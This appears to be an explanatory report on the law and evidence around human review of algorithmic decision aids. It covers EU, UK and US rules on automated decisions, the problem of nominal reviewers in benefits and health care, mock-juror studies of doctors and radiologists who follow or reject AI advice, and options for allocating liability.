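The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or withdraw those benefits. These requirements apply whether the software makes the decision or only advises, so adding a nominal reviewer does not remove them.

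Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

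In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, written for the French data protection authority's research lab, Barot (2024) interprets these duties as requiring a genuine alternative to the system's output. But the two articles set no minimum review time and give no one a right to a human decision. An agency might buy well-designed software and train its staff, then give them so many cases that they have no time to use either.

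The duties were due to apply to benefit systems from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. On that timetable, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind a benefits agency in December 2026.

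When a person makes a decision using a high-risk system's output, the Act also lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (Article 86, quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*). Douglas doubts that this will help much when the model is complex, because common methods of explaining such models only approximate how they work. An explanation could still reveal that the decision relied on a wrong fact, such as somebody else's income.

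### Two American rules for health care

US law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some health care rules draw a similar line. Under a federal statute, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

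*Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that recommends only one option. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. Software for urgent decisions is still likely to fail the last condition, because the professional may not have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

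If the hospital in the earlier example buys software that recommends observation and displays the test results and guideline behind its advice, that software could fall outside device regulation. The mammography systems described earlier are subject to device regulation because they analyse images, no matter how carefully radiologists check them.

The FDA's test depends on what the software is intended to do, so it cannot show whether a particular doctor reviewed anything. If software fails the test, its maker may need to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, but failing does not make the software illegal. The doctor may remain just as free to disagree with the software.

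Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

The California law mainly covers refusals, so insurers can still automate approvals. A doctor who approved a batch of medical-necessity denials without opening the files, as allegedly happened at Cigna in the dispute described earlier, would not satisfy the law today. But the law sets no minimum review time, and an insurer may argue that it refused a claim because of the plan's exclusions, not medical necessity. State insurance laws also generally do not cover health plans that employers fund themselves.

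### One caseworker and thirty seconds

Suppose a benefits agency uses software that scores claimants' fraud risk from 0 to 100. A claimant scores 87, and the software recommends suspending payments. A caseworker looks at the screen for 30 seconds and approves the suspension. Staff at the agency approve 98% of such recommendations.

The table applies the European and UK tests to this case. The intelligence services rule doesn't govern benefits and is included only for comparison.

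| Test | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the suspension | Did it rest solely on automated processing? | Disputed, because a person approved it but may have done so as a matter of routine |
| GDPR after SCHUFA, applied to the score | Do staff draw strongly on the score? | Yes, if the judgment covers scores an agency produces for itself |
| UK Article 22A | Was the caseworker meaningfully involved? | Probably not, unless 30 seconds was enough to consider the relevant data |
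| UK duty to inquire | Could a reasonable authority have thought it knew enough? | Depends largely on what the agency knows about the score |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Could a competent, trained caseworker understand and override the score? | Depends on the software, the training and the caseworker's authority, once the duties apply |
| UK rule for intelligence services | Did a person have an opportunity to intervene? | Yes, so the decision is not automated |

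Thirty seconds may be enough for some reviews. If the claimant declared an income of £400 and payroll records show £1,400, the caseworker can see the mismatch at once. Checking whether the record belongs to another person with the same name takes longer. Barot also notes that people follow an algorithm's suggestions closely when they have very little time to deliberate.

If the caseworker instead spends ten minutes on the file and phones the claimant, UK law would probably treat the decision as human. Under SCHUFA it may still count as automated, because staff could still approve 98% of the recommendations. The agency may also breach the duty to inquire if it has never checked how many people with high scores committed fraud. If the score only triggers a letter asking for payslips, the decision may not be significant enough for Article 22 or its UK replacement to apply.

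The suspension could be lawful even if it counts as automated. In the EU, national law could authorise it if that law included safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a possible reason. In the UK, the agency would have to provide the four safeguards and meet the stricter conditions if the score used health data, as it might for a disability benefit.

A claimant whose suspension counts as a human decision has other rights, however long the caseworker spent reviewing it. Counsel's *Good decision-making* notes that UK benefits rules entitle people to a written explanation of decisions they can appeal, and that public authorities must consider the effects on equality.

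Neither of the American health rules covers this case, but similar rules would also give different answers. A test like the FDA's would depend on whether the software showed the caseworker why the claimant scored 87, while a rule like California's would depend on whether the caseworker considered this claimant's circumstances before stopping the money. If the software displayed its reasons but the caseworker ignored them, the decision could pass the first test and fail the second.

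### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

A law that attaches safeguards only to automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. Suppose an agency suspends payments to 10,000 claimants a year. Reviewing each case for 30 seconds would take about 83 staff hours. If the agency instead treated the suspensions as automated, and 2,000 claimants asked for human intervention at 30 minutes each, it would need 1,000 hours. If the 30-second reviews satisfied the law, the agency would save over 900 hours, and those 2,000 people would not get a proper review.

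An agency probably has more reason to claim that a person made a decision where the law forbids automating it than where the law only adds duties. For ordinary personal data, a UK agency can automate openly if it provides the safeguards, whereas an EU agency first needs one of the three exceptions. Both face tighter restrictions on health data, so both have more reason to claim that a person decided.

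Organisations may also misclassify their own systems by mistake. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the UK regulator spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many had described their tools as decision support. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this mistake is, but the finding shows why an organisation's own label is poor evidence of whether its decisions are solely automated.

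In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes what a review needs in order to work. Most of these criteria match the conditions for a real choice described earlier: a way to intervene, relevant information, real power to override and enough time. The EDPS adds "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing harm to the people affected. It presents the criteria as practical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

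The condition about intentions goes beyond most of the legal tests. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients, staff could in theory override the automated debt notices. But the EDPS reports that performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without reviewing them properly. It also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. So even a trained reviewer with enough time may fail to protect a claimant if the agency rewards suspensions.

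Local conditions can also stop staff from using their formal power to change a decision. Poland's employment offices used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A legal test based only on the national rules would have missed these obstacles.

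The EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default" for organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations. These organisations should treat the system as if it were operating by itself and provide effective oversight. If a law adopted this presumption and applied the same safeguards as for automated decisions, an agency could not avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. As under Green's proposal, the agency would first have to show that its reviews work, so even agencies with careful staff would have to collect evidence.

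Planting errors, as described earlier, is one way to collect evidence of whether human reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable times, then immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A benefits agency could mix invented claimants with wrongly high scores into its caseworkers' queue and show a regulator the results.

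## Why a person remains liable

A planted error that a caseworker misses harms nobody, but a real one may leave a claimant without the money for their rent. The first person the claimant can name is the official who signed the decision. Whether that official should be held liable is a separate question from whether they really made the decision.

### Four kinds of responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) lists four kinds of responsibility that lawyers and philosophers distinguish. In a single case, a person can bear some of them and not others. In the earlier example, the hospital's software missed a blood test and displayed a 2% risk of illness instead of 10%. Suppose the doctor sends the patient home, but the patient is ill and suffers lasting harm.

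| Kind | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Contributing to the outcome | The software's error and the doctor's decision both contributed |
| Role responsibility | Having duties that come with a position | The doctor is in charge of the patient's care |
| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame | The doctor deserves blame if they had time to notice the missing test and didn't look |
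| Liability | Owing compensation or facing a legal sanction | The doctor, the hospital and the software's maker are all candidates |

If the risk really had been 2%, the doctor's decision would still have contributed to the harm, but it would have been right, and the doctor would deserve no blame. A hospital may also have to pay for an employee's mistake even if no manager did anything wrong.

### The argument for holding the decision-maker liable

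The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The decision-maker had the authority to choose.
2. They owed a duty of care to the person affected.
3. They could have chosen differently.
4. Nobody can sue or punish a software system.
5. Therefore, the decision-maker is liable for the harm.

Authority over a decision is not enough to make a person liable for it. US and English law, for example, generally protect judges from claims for damages over their judicial decisions. A doctor owes patients a duty of care, but the hospital and the company that made the decision aid may owe them one too.

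It is easy to cite a rulebook as evidence that the doctor could have chosen differently, but the doctor may have lacked the time or information to do so. The software has no money to pay damages and nothing to lose from punishment, so a claim has to be against a person or an organisation, but this doesn't explain why it should be against the doctor.

The five steps above establish only that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, not whether the doctor acted carefully. In the United States and Germany, a patient claiming malpractice generally also has to prove that the doctor breached that duty and thereby caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The five steps therefore make the doctor a possible defendant, and often a convenient one, because the doctor's name is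 on the record and the duty is beyond dispute.

### Following or rejecting right and wrong advice

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Courts used to judge doctors mainly by what other doctors customarily did. According to Tacconelli and colleagues, the standard has moved towards what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances, given the available knowledge and resources. With a decision aid, there are four possible cases, because the advice can be right or wrong and the doctor can follow or reject it. "Right" advice here means the best option on the evidence available at the time.

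| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor followed it** | Usually no breach, even if the patient comes to harm through bad luck | A breach if a reasonable doctor would have noticed the error |
| **The doctor rejected it** | A breach if a reasonable doctor would have followed it | Usually no breach, unless the doctor's own choice was also careless |

A doctor who saw "2%" and had no sign that a test was missing may have acted reasonably in sending the patient home. If the patient could barely stand, a reasonable doctor would probably have looked again. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* discusses a harder case, in which a physician suspects an abnormality on a scan, the AI reports none, and the physician withdraws the finding. Japan's health ministry stated in 2018 that AI is a tool and that the physician bears final responsibility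 for the diagnosis, so the AI's answer is unlikely to be a complete excuse. However, *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* notes that physicians in the EU give no warranty against technical errors in a device, and that the profession has not yet developed standards for using AI.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor who rejects correct advice from software that is more accurate on average is not automatically negligent, because the law's standard is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on. This fits the knee MRI study described earlier, where the system was more accurate overall but radiologists who rejected its advice were still right 46% of the time. A doctor with a specific reason to make an exception may therefore be acting reasonably, but a vague feeling alone is a weaker defence.

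The standard of care can change as more doctors use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that failing to use AI is not yet negligent because using it is not yet customary. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that if a tool becomes standard in a field, a physician could be negligent for not using it when it would have prevented an error.

Few courts have had to decide such questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The regulator of UK doctors had also received referrals about misuse of AI, which can lead to professional sanctions even if nobody owes compensation. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a system's recommendation,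 and to give a reason other than that the system made it.

### The employer and the maker

A patient can often sue the hospital as well as the doctor. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work. The hospital may also be at fault itself, for example if it bought software without testing it or gave doctors 30 seconds per patient. If the doctor did nothing wrong, vicarious liability does not apply, and the patient has to prove a fault in how the hospital was run.

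In the United States, the learned-intermediary doctrine is an obstacle to claims against the makers of prescription drugs and devices. Under this rule, a maker meets its duty to warn by giving adequate warnings to the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what matters to the patient. Bexis (2026) finds support for the rule in all 50 states, including 37 where the highest court or a statute has adopted it.

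*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* points out that the doctrine covers only claims that the maker failed to warn patients, not claims that the software was badly designed. Suppose a maker learns that its software underestimates risk in pregnant women. A pregnant patient can't sue the maker for not warning her if it clearly warned the doctors who use the software, but the doctrine doesn't protect the maker if it warned nobody.

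The doctrine assumes that doctors can judge how a general warning applies to a particular patient. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that this assumption fits language models badly, because a model can produce convincing but false evidence that the developer is better placed to detect than the doctor. This is a good objection to relying on the doctor to check every output. But doctors can't inspect a drug's chemistry either, and they still use its trial results. They could use a program's error rates in the same way if its maker published them for different kinds of patient.

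Makers can also protect themselves by contract. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a US case about software for preventing heart disease. The licence left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care in negligence on those matters. The patient, who had no say in the licence, bore part of the consequences.

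### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes it easier for a patient to claim against a maker. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. The maker's liability is strict, so the patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

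Suppose the hospital bought its software after that date, and the patient sues the maker over the missing blood test. The claim could go as follows:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the maker to disclose relevant records.
2. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the software was defective. It makes the same presumption if the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
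3. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.
5. The maker can try to rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

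The maker can't pay the patient less on the grounds that the doctor should have noticed the missing test. National law may let the maker recover some of the money from the doctor or the hospital afterwards. Under the directive, a clause like the one in the HeartWise licence would not limit the maker's liability to the patient.

An incorrect prediction is not necessarily a defect. Some patients with a correctly estimated 2% risk will be ill, and the maker can reply that no one was entitled to expect certainty. Releasing a better version later does not prove a defect either. A failure to collect available test results is much easier to call a defect.

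The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so if an agency wrongly stops a tenant's benefit or a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, that person usually has to rely on other laws. A hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, as can an organisation that substantially modifies a product and puts it back into service.

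The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act's oversight duties do not specify who compensates a patient, so claims against doctors and hospitals still depend mainly on national law.

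### What mock jurors think of standard and non-standard advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen warned in 2019 that malpractice law could discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether ordinary people also favour standard care when they judge doctors. The 1,356 US adults whose answers they analysed each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed.

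Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US juries weigh evidence from experts hired by each side.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
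|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A doctor who rejects standard advice also gives a non-standard dose, so the first two rows differ in both the dose and whether the AI supported it. In 2020, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose. Participants also rated the standard dose 0.68 points above the non-standard one, whether the AI supported both or neither. By 2023, the effect of the AI's support among US adults had shrunk to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size, and the effect of the standard dose had shrunk to 0.29. Attitudes may have changed, but the later study also worded its question differently and told participants to imagine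 a lawsuit.

In these results, standard care was not always the safest choice for a doctor. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, US adults in 2020 rated doctors slightly higher for accepting it than for rejecting it. In the three later groups, the ratings for the two responses were statistically equivalent.

In this story, the doctors either followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Tobia and colleagues' participants judged the doctors who rejected right advice more harshly. Even so, the average rating was above the middle of the scale in every group and condition except one.

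### Radiologists who disagree with AI

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied how mock jurors judge a radiologist who misses an abnormality on a scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 jurors read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient or the family because they thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

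| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Missed it too, and jurors knew that 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Found it, and jurors knew that half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist's defence was weaker if an AI had found the abnormality the radiologist missed, but did not change significantly if the AI had missed it too. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes.

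The harsher judgement may be reasonable rather than prejudiced, because an alarm is evidence that a careful radiologist should consider. Jurors may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from the error rate. If half of an AI's alarms are false, an alarm still means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again.

In a 2026 study, Bernstein and other researchers asked whether jurors' views of a radiologist's liability depend on when the radiologist reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes 282 mock jurors who read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag, 74 of 140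 (53%) did.

The harm and the mistake were the same in both versions, so jurors seem to have judged how carefully the radiologist worked, which is what negligence law requires. But the study can't show whether the second reading mattered or only the independent first one. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether double reading would help when the AI also misses the bleed.

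### What mock jurors can and cannot show

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that a single fact, such as an AI's alarm, changes people's judgements. They are much weaker evidence of how often doctors would lose in court. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury sees them, though the likely verdict can still affect the size of a settlement. The German physicians worked at academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than court-appointed experts.

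The remaining participants were also unusually attentive. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 people for failing comprehension checks, although including them did not change the results. The analysis of the later experiment included only 1,202 of the 2,291 US participants.

Every story ended in harm, so the experiments leave out how likely each choice was to cause it, as Tobia and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of liability if harm occurs. Suppose a doctor thinks the AI's advice carries a 10% risk of serious harm and their own plan 5%. If the chance of liability is 50% for following wrong advice and 73% for rejecting right advice, as in the brain-bleed figures, the doctor's overall risk is 5% for following the AI and 3.7% for rejecting it. The safer plan for the patient is then also safer for the doctor.

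If the doctor's own plan carries an 8% risk, it is still better for the patient, but the doctor's legal risk rises to 5.8%. With these figures, a doctor would have a legal incentive to choose the worse option whenever their own plan reduces the risk of harm by less than about a third.

In radiology, the same pressure leads to more tests. Penn State quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, as saying that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI are too severe. A radiologist who orders another scan after every alarm avoids the most damaging position in court, even when they are fairly sure that the alarm is false. Patients then face unnecessary follow-up and the anxiety it causes.

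### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. For example, a hospital's managers might choose the software, hide its evidence and set a target of 60 patients an hour. If the software is wrong, the doctor who signed the discharge form could still be blamed.

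Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents an attempt to build this objection into the law. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta compares Spain and France and argues that a person's formal presence should not be enough for fault-based liability. A court should establish whether the person had effective control and whether they used it. Control has four conditions:

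- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene.

The doctor with 60 patients an hour fails at least the third condition. Another doctor might have ten minutes, a screen that marks the blood test as missing, and a manager who supports overrides. If that doctor approves the discharge without looking, there is a much better reason to hold them liable than the first doctor, because they had control and didn't use it.

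A person who fails to exercise control is liable only if that failure caused the harm. If a proper review would have revealed the missing test in only 40% of such cases, a court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject the claim. A court applying the doctrine of loss of chance could instead award compensation for the 40% chance that the patient lost.

Silva Urdaneta also denies that liability automatically passes to the hospital or the maker when the doctor lacked control. The court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered. This is fairer than blaming whoever signed, but if the doctor, the hospital and the maker each acted reasonably, a patient who has to prove fault may receive nothing.

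### Measuring a person's contribution

Douer and Meyer propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to a series of aided decisions. If *Y* is the system's output and *X* is the person's choice, the contribution is:

*H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the person's choice for someone who hasn't seen the system's output, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once they've seen it. The person's contribution is 0% if they always follow the system, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if their choices are unrelated to its output.

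Suppose software recommends suspending payments for half of all claimants, and a caseworker rejects 2% of the recommendations to suspend and 2% of those to continue. If we don't know the software's recommendation, the caseworker's choice is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty to 0.14 bits, so the caseworker's contribution is 14%. If the caseworker rejects 10% of each kind of recommendation instead, the contribution is 47%.

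Douer and Meyer tested the measure with 60 students, who judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. A system showed them a red or green signal to help them decide. The table compares their actual contribution with what it would have been if they had made the best use of the signal.

| Participants | System | Best use | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
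| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

When the system was accurate, less accurate participants contributed almost four times as much as they should have. As a result, they were worse at telling defective items from non-defective ones than the system was alone. A rule requiring people to contribute more would have made their decisions worse.

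The system's threshold also matters. The model predicts that the best contribution in this case would rise from 12% to 73% if the accurate system used a threshold suited to someone much more worried about missing defects. Only about half of the system's red signals would then be correct, so the person would have more to decide.

The measure supports Elish's objection by showing that a person with a formal role may have very little influence. But it can't determine who should pay. Like the override rate, it doesn't distinguish well-founded departures from random ones. A caseworker who studies every file but always agrees with the software scores 0%. The measure is also an average, so it doesn't show who decided the result for one claimant.

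People do not judge responsibility by contribution alone. Participants said that a person using the accurate system had less responsibility than one using the less accurate system. They still gave average ratings of 4.3 and 5.0 out of 7 to the statement that a human using the accurate system "remains responsible" for the process.

### Other ways to share the loss

One reply to the objection is that negligence law can already take a lack of control into account, since the standard is reasonable care in the circumstances. A doctor who has 30 seconds to review a decision isn't required to do a ten-minute check. But the doctor may still be at fault for signing thousands of decisions without telling anyone that the reviews are meaningless. Another reply is that people check less carefully if they never face consequences. This supports holding them liable for skipping checks they could have made,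 but not for every error in the software.

Changing who pays also changes how much doctors rely on an aid:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Likely effect on following the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for fault | A careless doctor, or their employer | Favours whatever courts consider reasonable, which may often be the aid's advice |
| Protection for following the aid | Not the doctor, if they followed it | Favours following it even when the doctor knows better |
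| Fixed shares | The doctor's side and the maker | Gives doctors less reason to check and the maker more reason to improve the aid |
| Strict liability for the hospital | The hospital, whatever the doctor chose | Favours neither following nor overriding |
| Insurance fund | A fund that hospitals and makers pay into | Favours neither, but gives less reason for care if everyone pays the same premium |

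Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, expect doctors to rely more on AI if the law shields them for using it, even when its recommendations are counterintuitive. That protection would help hospitals whose doctors reject too much good advice. Where doctors defer too much to the AI (automation bias), it would remove one of their reasons to object.

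*Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of radiologists favoured sharing liability with the maker, and the same percentage expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility. If the shares are fixed, each side may do too little to prevent harm. Suppose a check takes €20 of a doctor's time and prevents a €100,000 harm in one case out of 1,000. It saves €100 on average, so it is worth doing. But a hospital that pays for only 10% of the harm saves €10 on average from a €20 check, so it has a financial reason to skip it. The maker pays the other 90% but can't make the doctor check. Shares based on each side's fault would reduce this problem, though working them out takes time and expert evidence.

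Strict liability gives makers a reason to fix defects that no doctor could see. It may also encourage them to set low thresholds, because a patient with a missed illness is much more likely to sue than a healthy one who spends a night under observation. The hospital would pay for the extra beds, and its doctors would face more alarms that they are afraid to reject. *Beyond Automation* recommends assessing product defects, organisational failures and professional faults separately. A maker could then be liable for the missing blood test and a hospital for the 60-patient target, but neither finding would excuse a doctor who ignored an obvious warning.

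Strict liability for the hospital would deal with the imbalance found in the juror experiments. The hospital would pay the same for harm whether the doctor had overridden the software or agreed with it, so it would want doctors to choose whichever option harms fewer patients. It could also change the software, the staffing and the time for each case, which an individual doctor can't do. However, it would pay for some harm that nobody could have prevented, and might avoid the riskiest patients unless the rules limited compensation to avoidable harm.

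An insurance fund could compensate patients without making them prove who was at fault. The European Union's directive allows member states to use such schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when nobody is liable under its rules or the liable company is insolvent. A broader fund could cover every avoidable injury from an aided decision. The insurer could preserve the incentive to take care by charging a hospital less if its doctors catch most planted errors, and charging a maker more if its software causes more claims than similar products.
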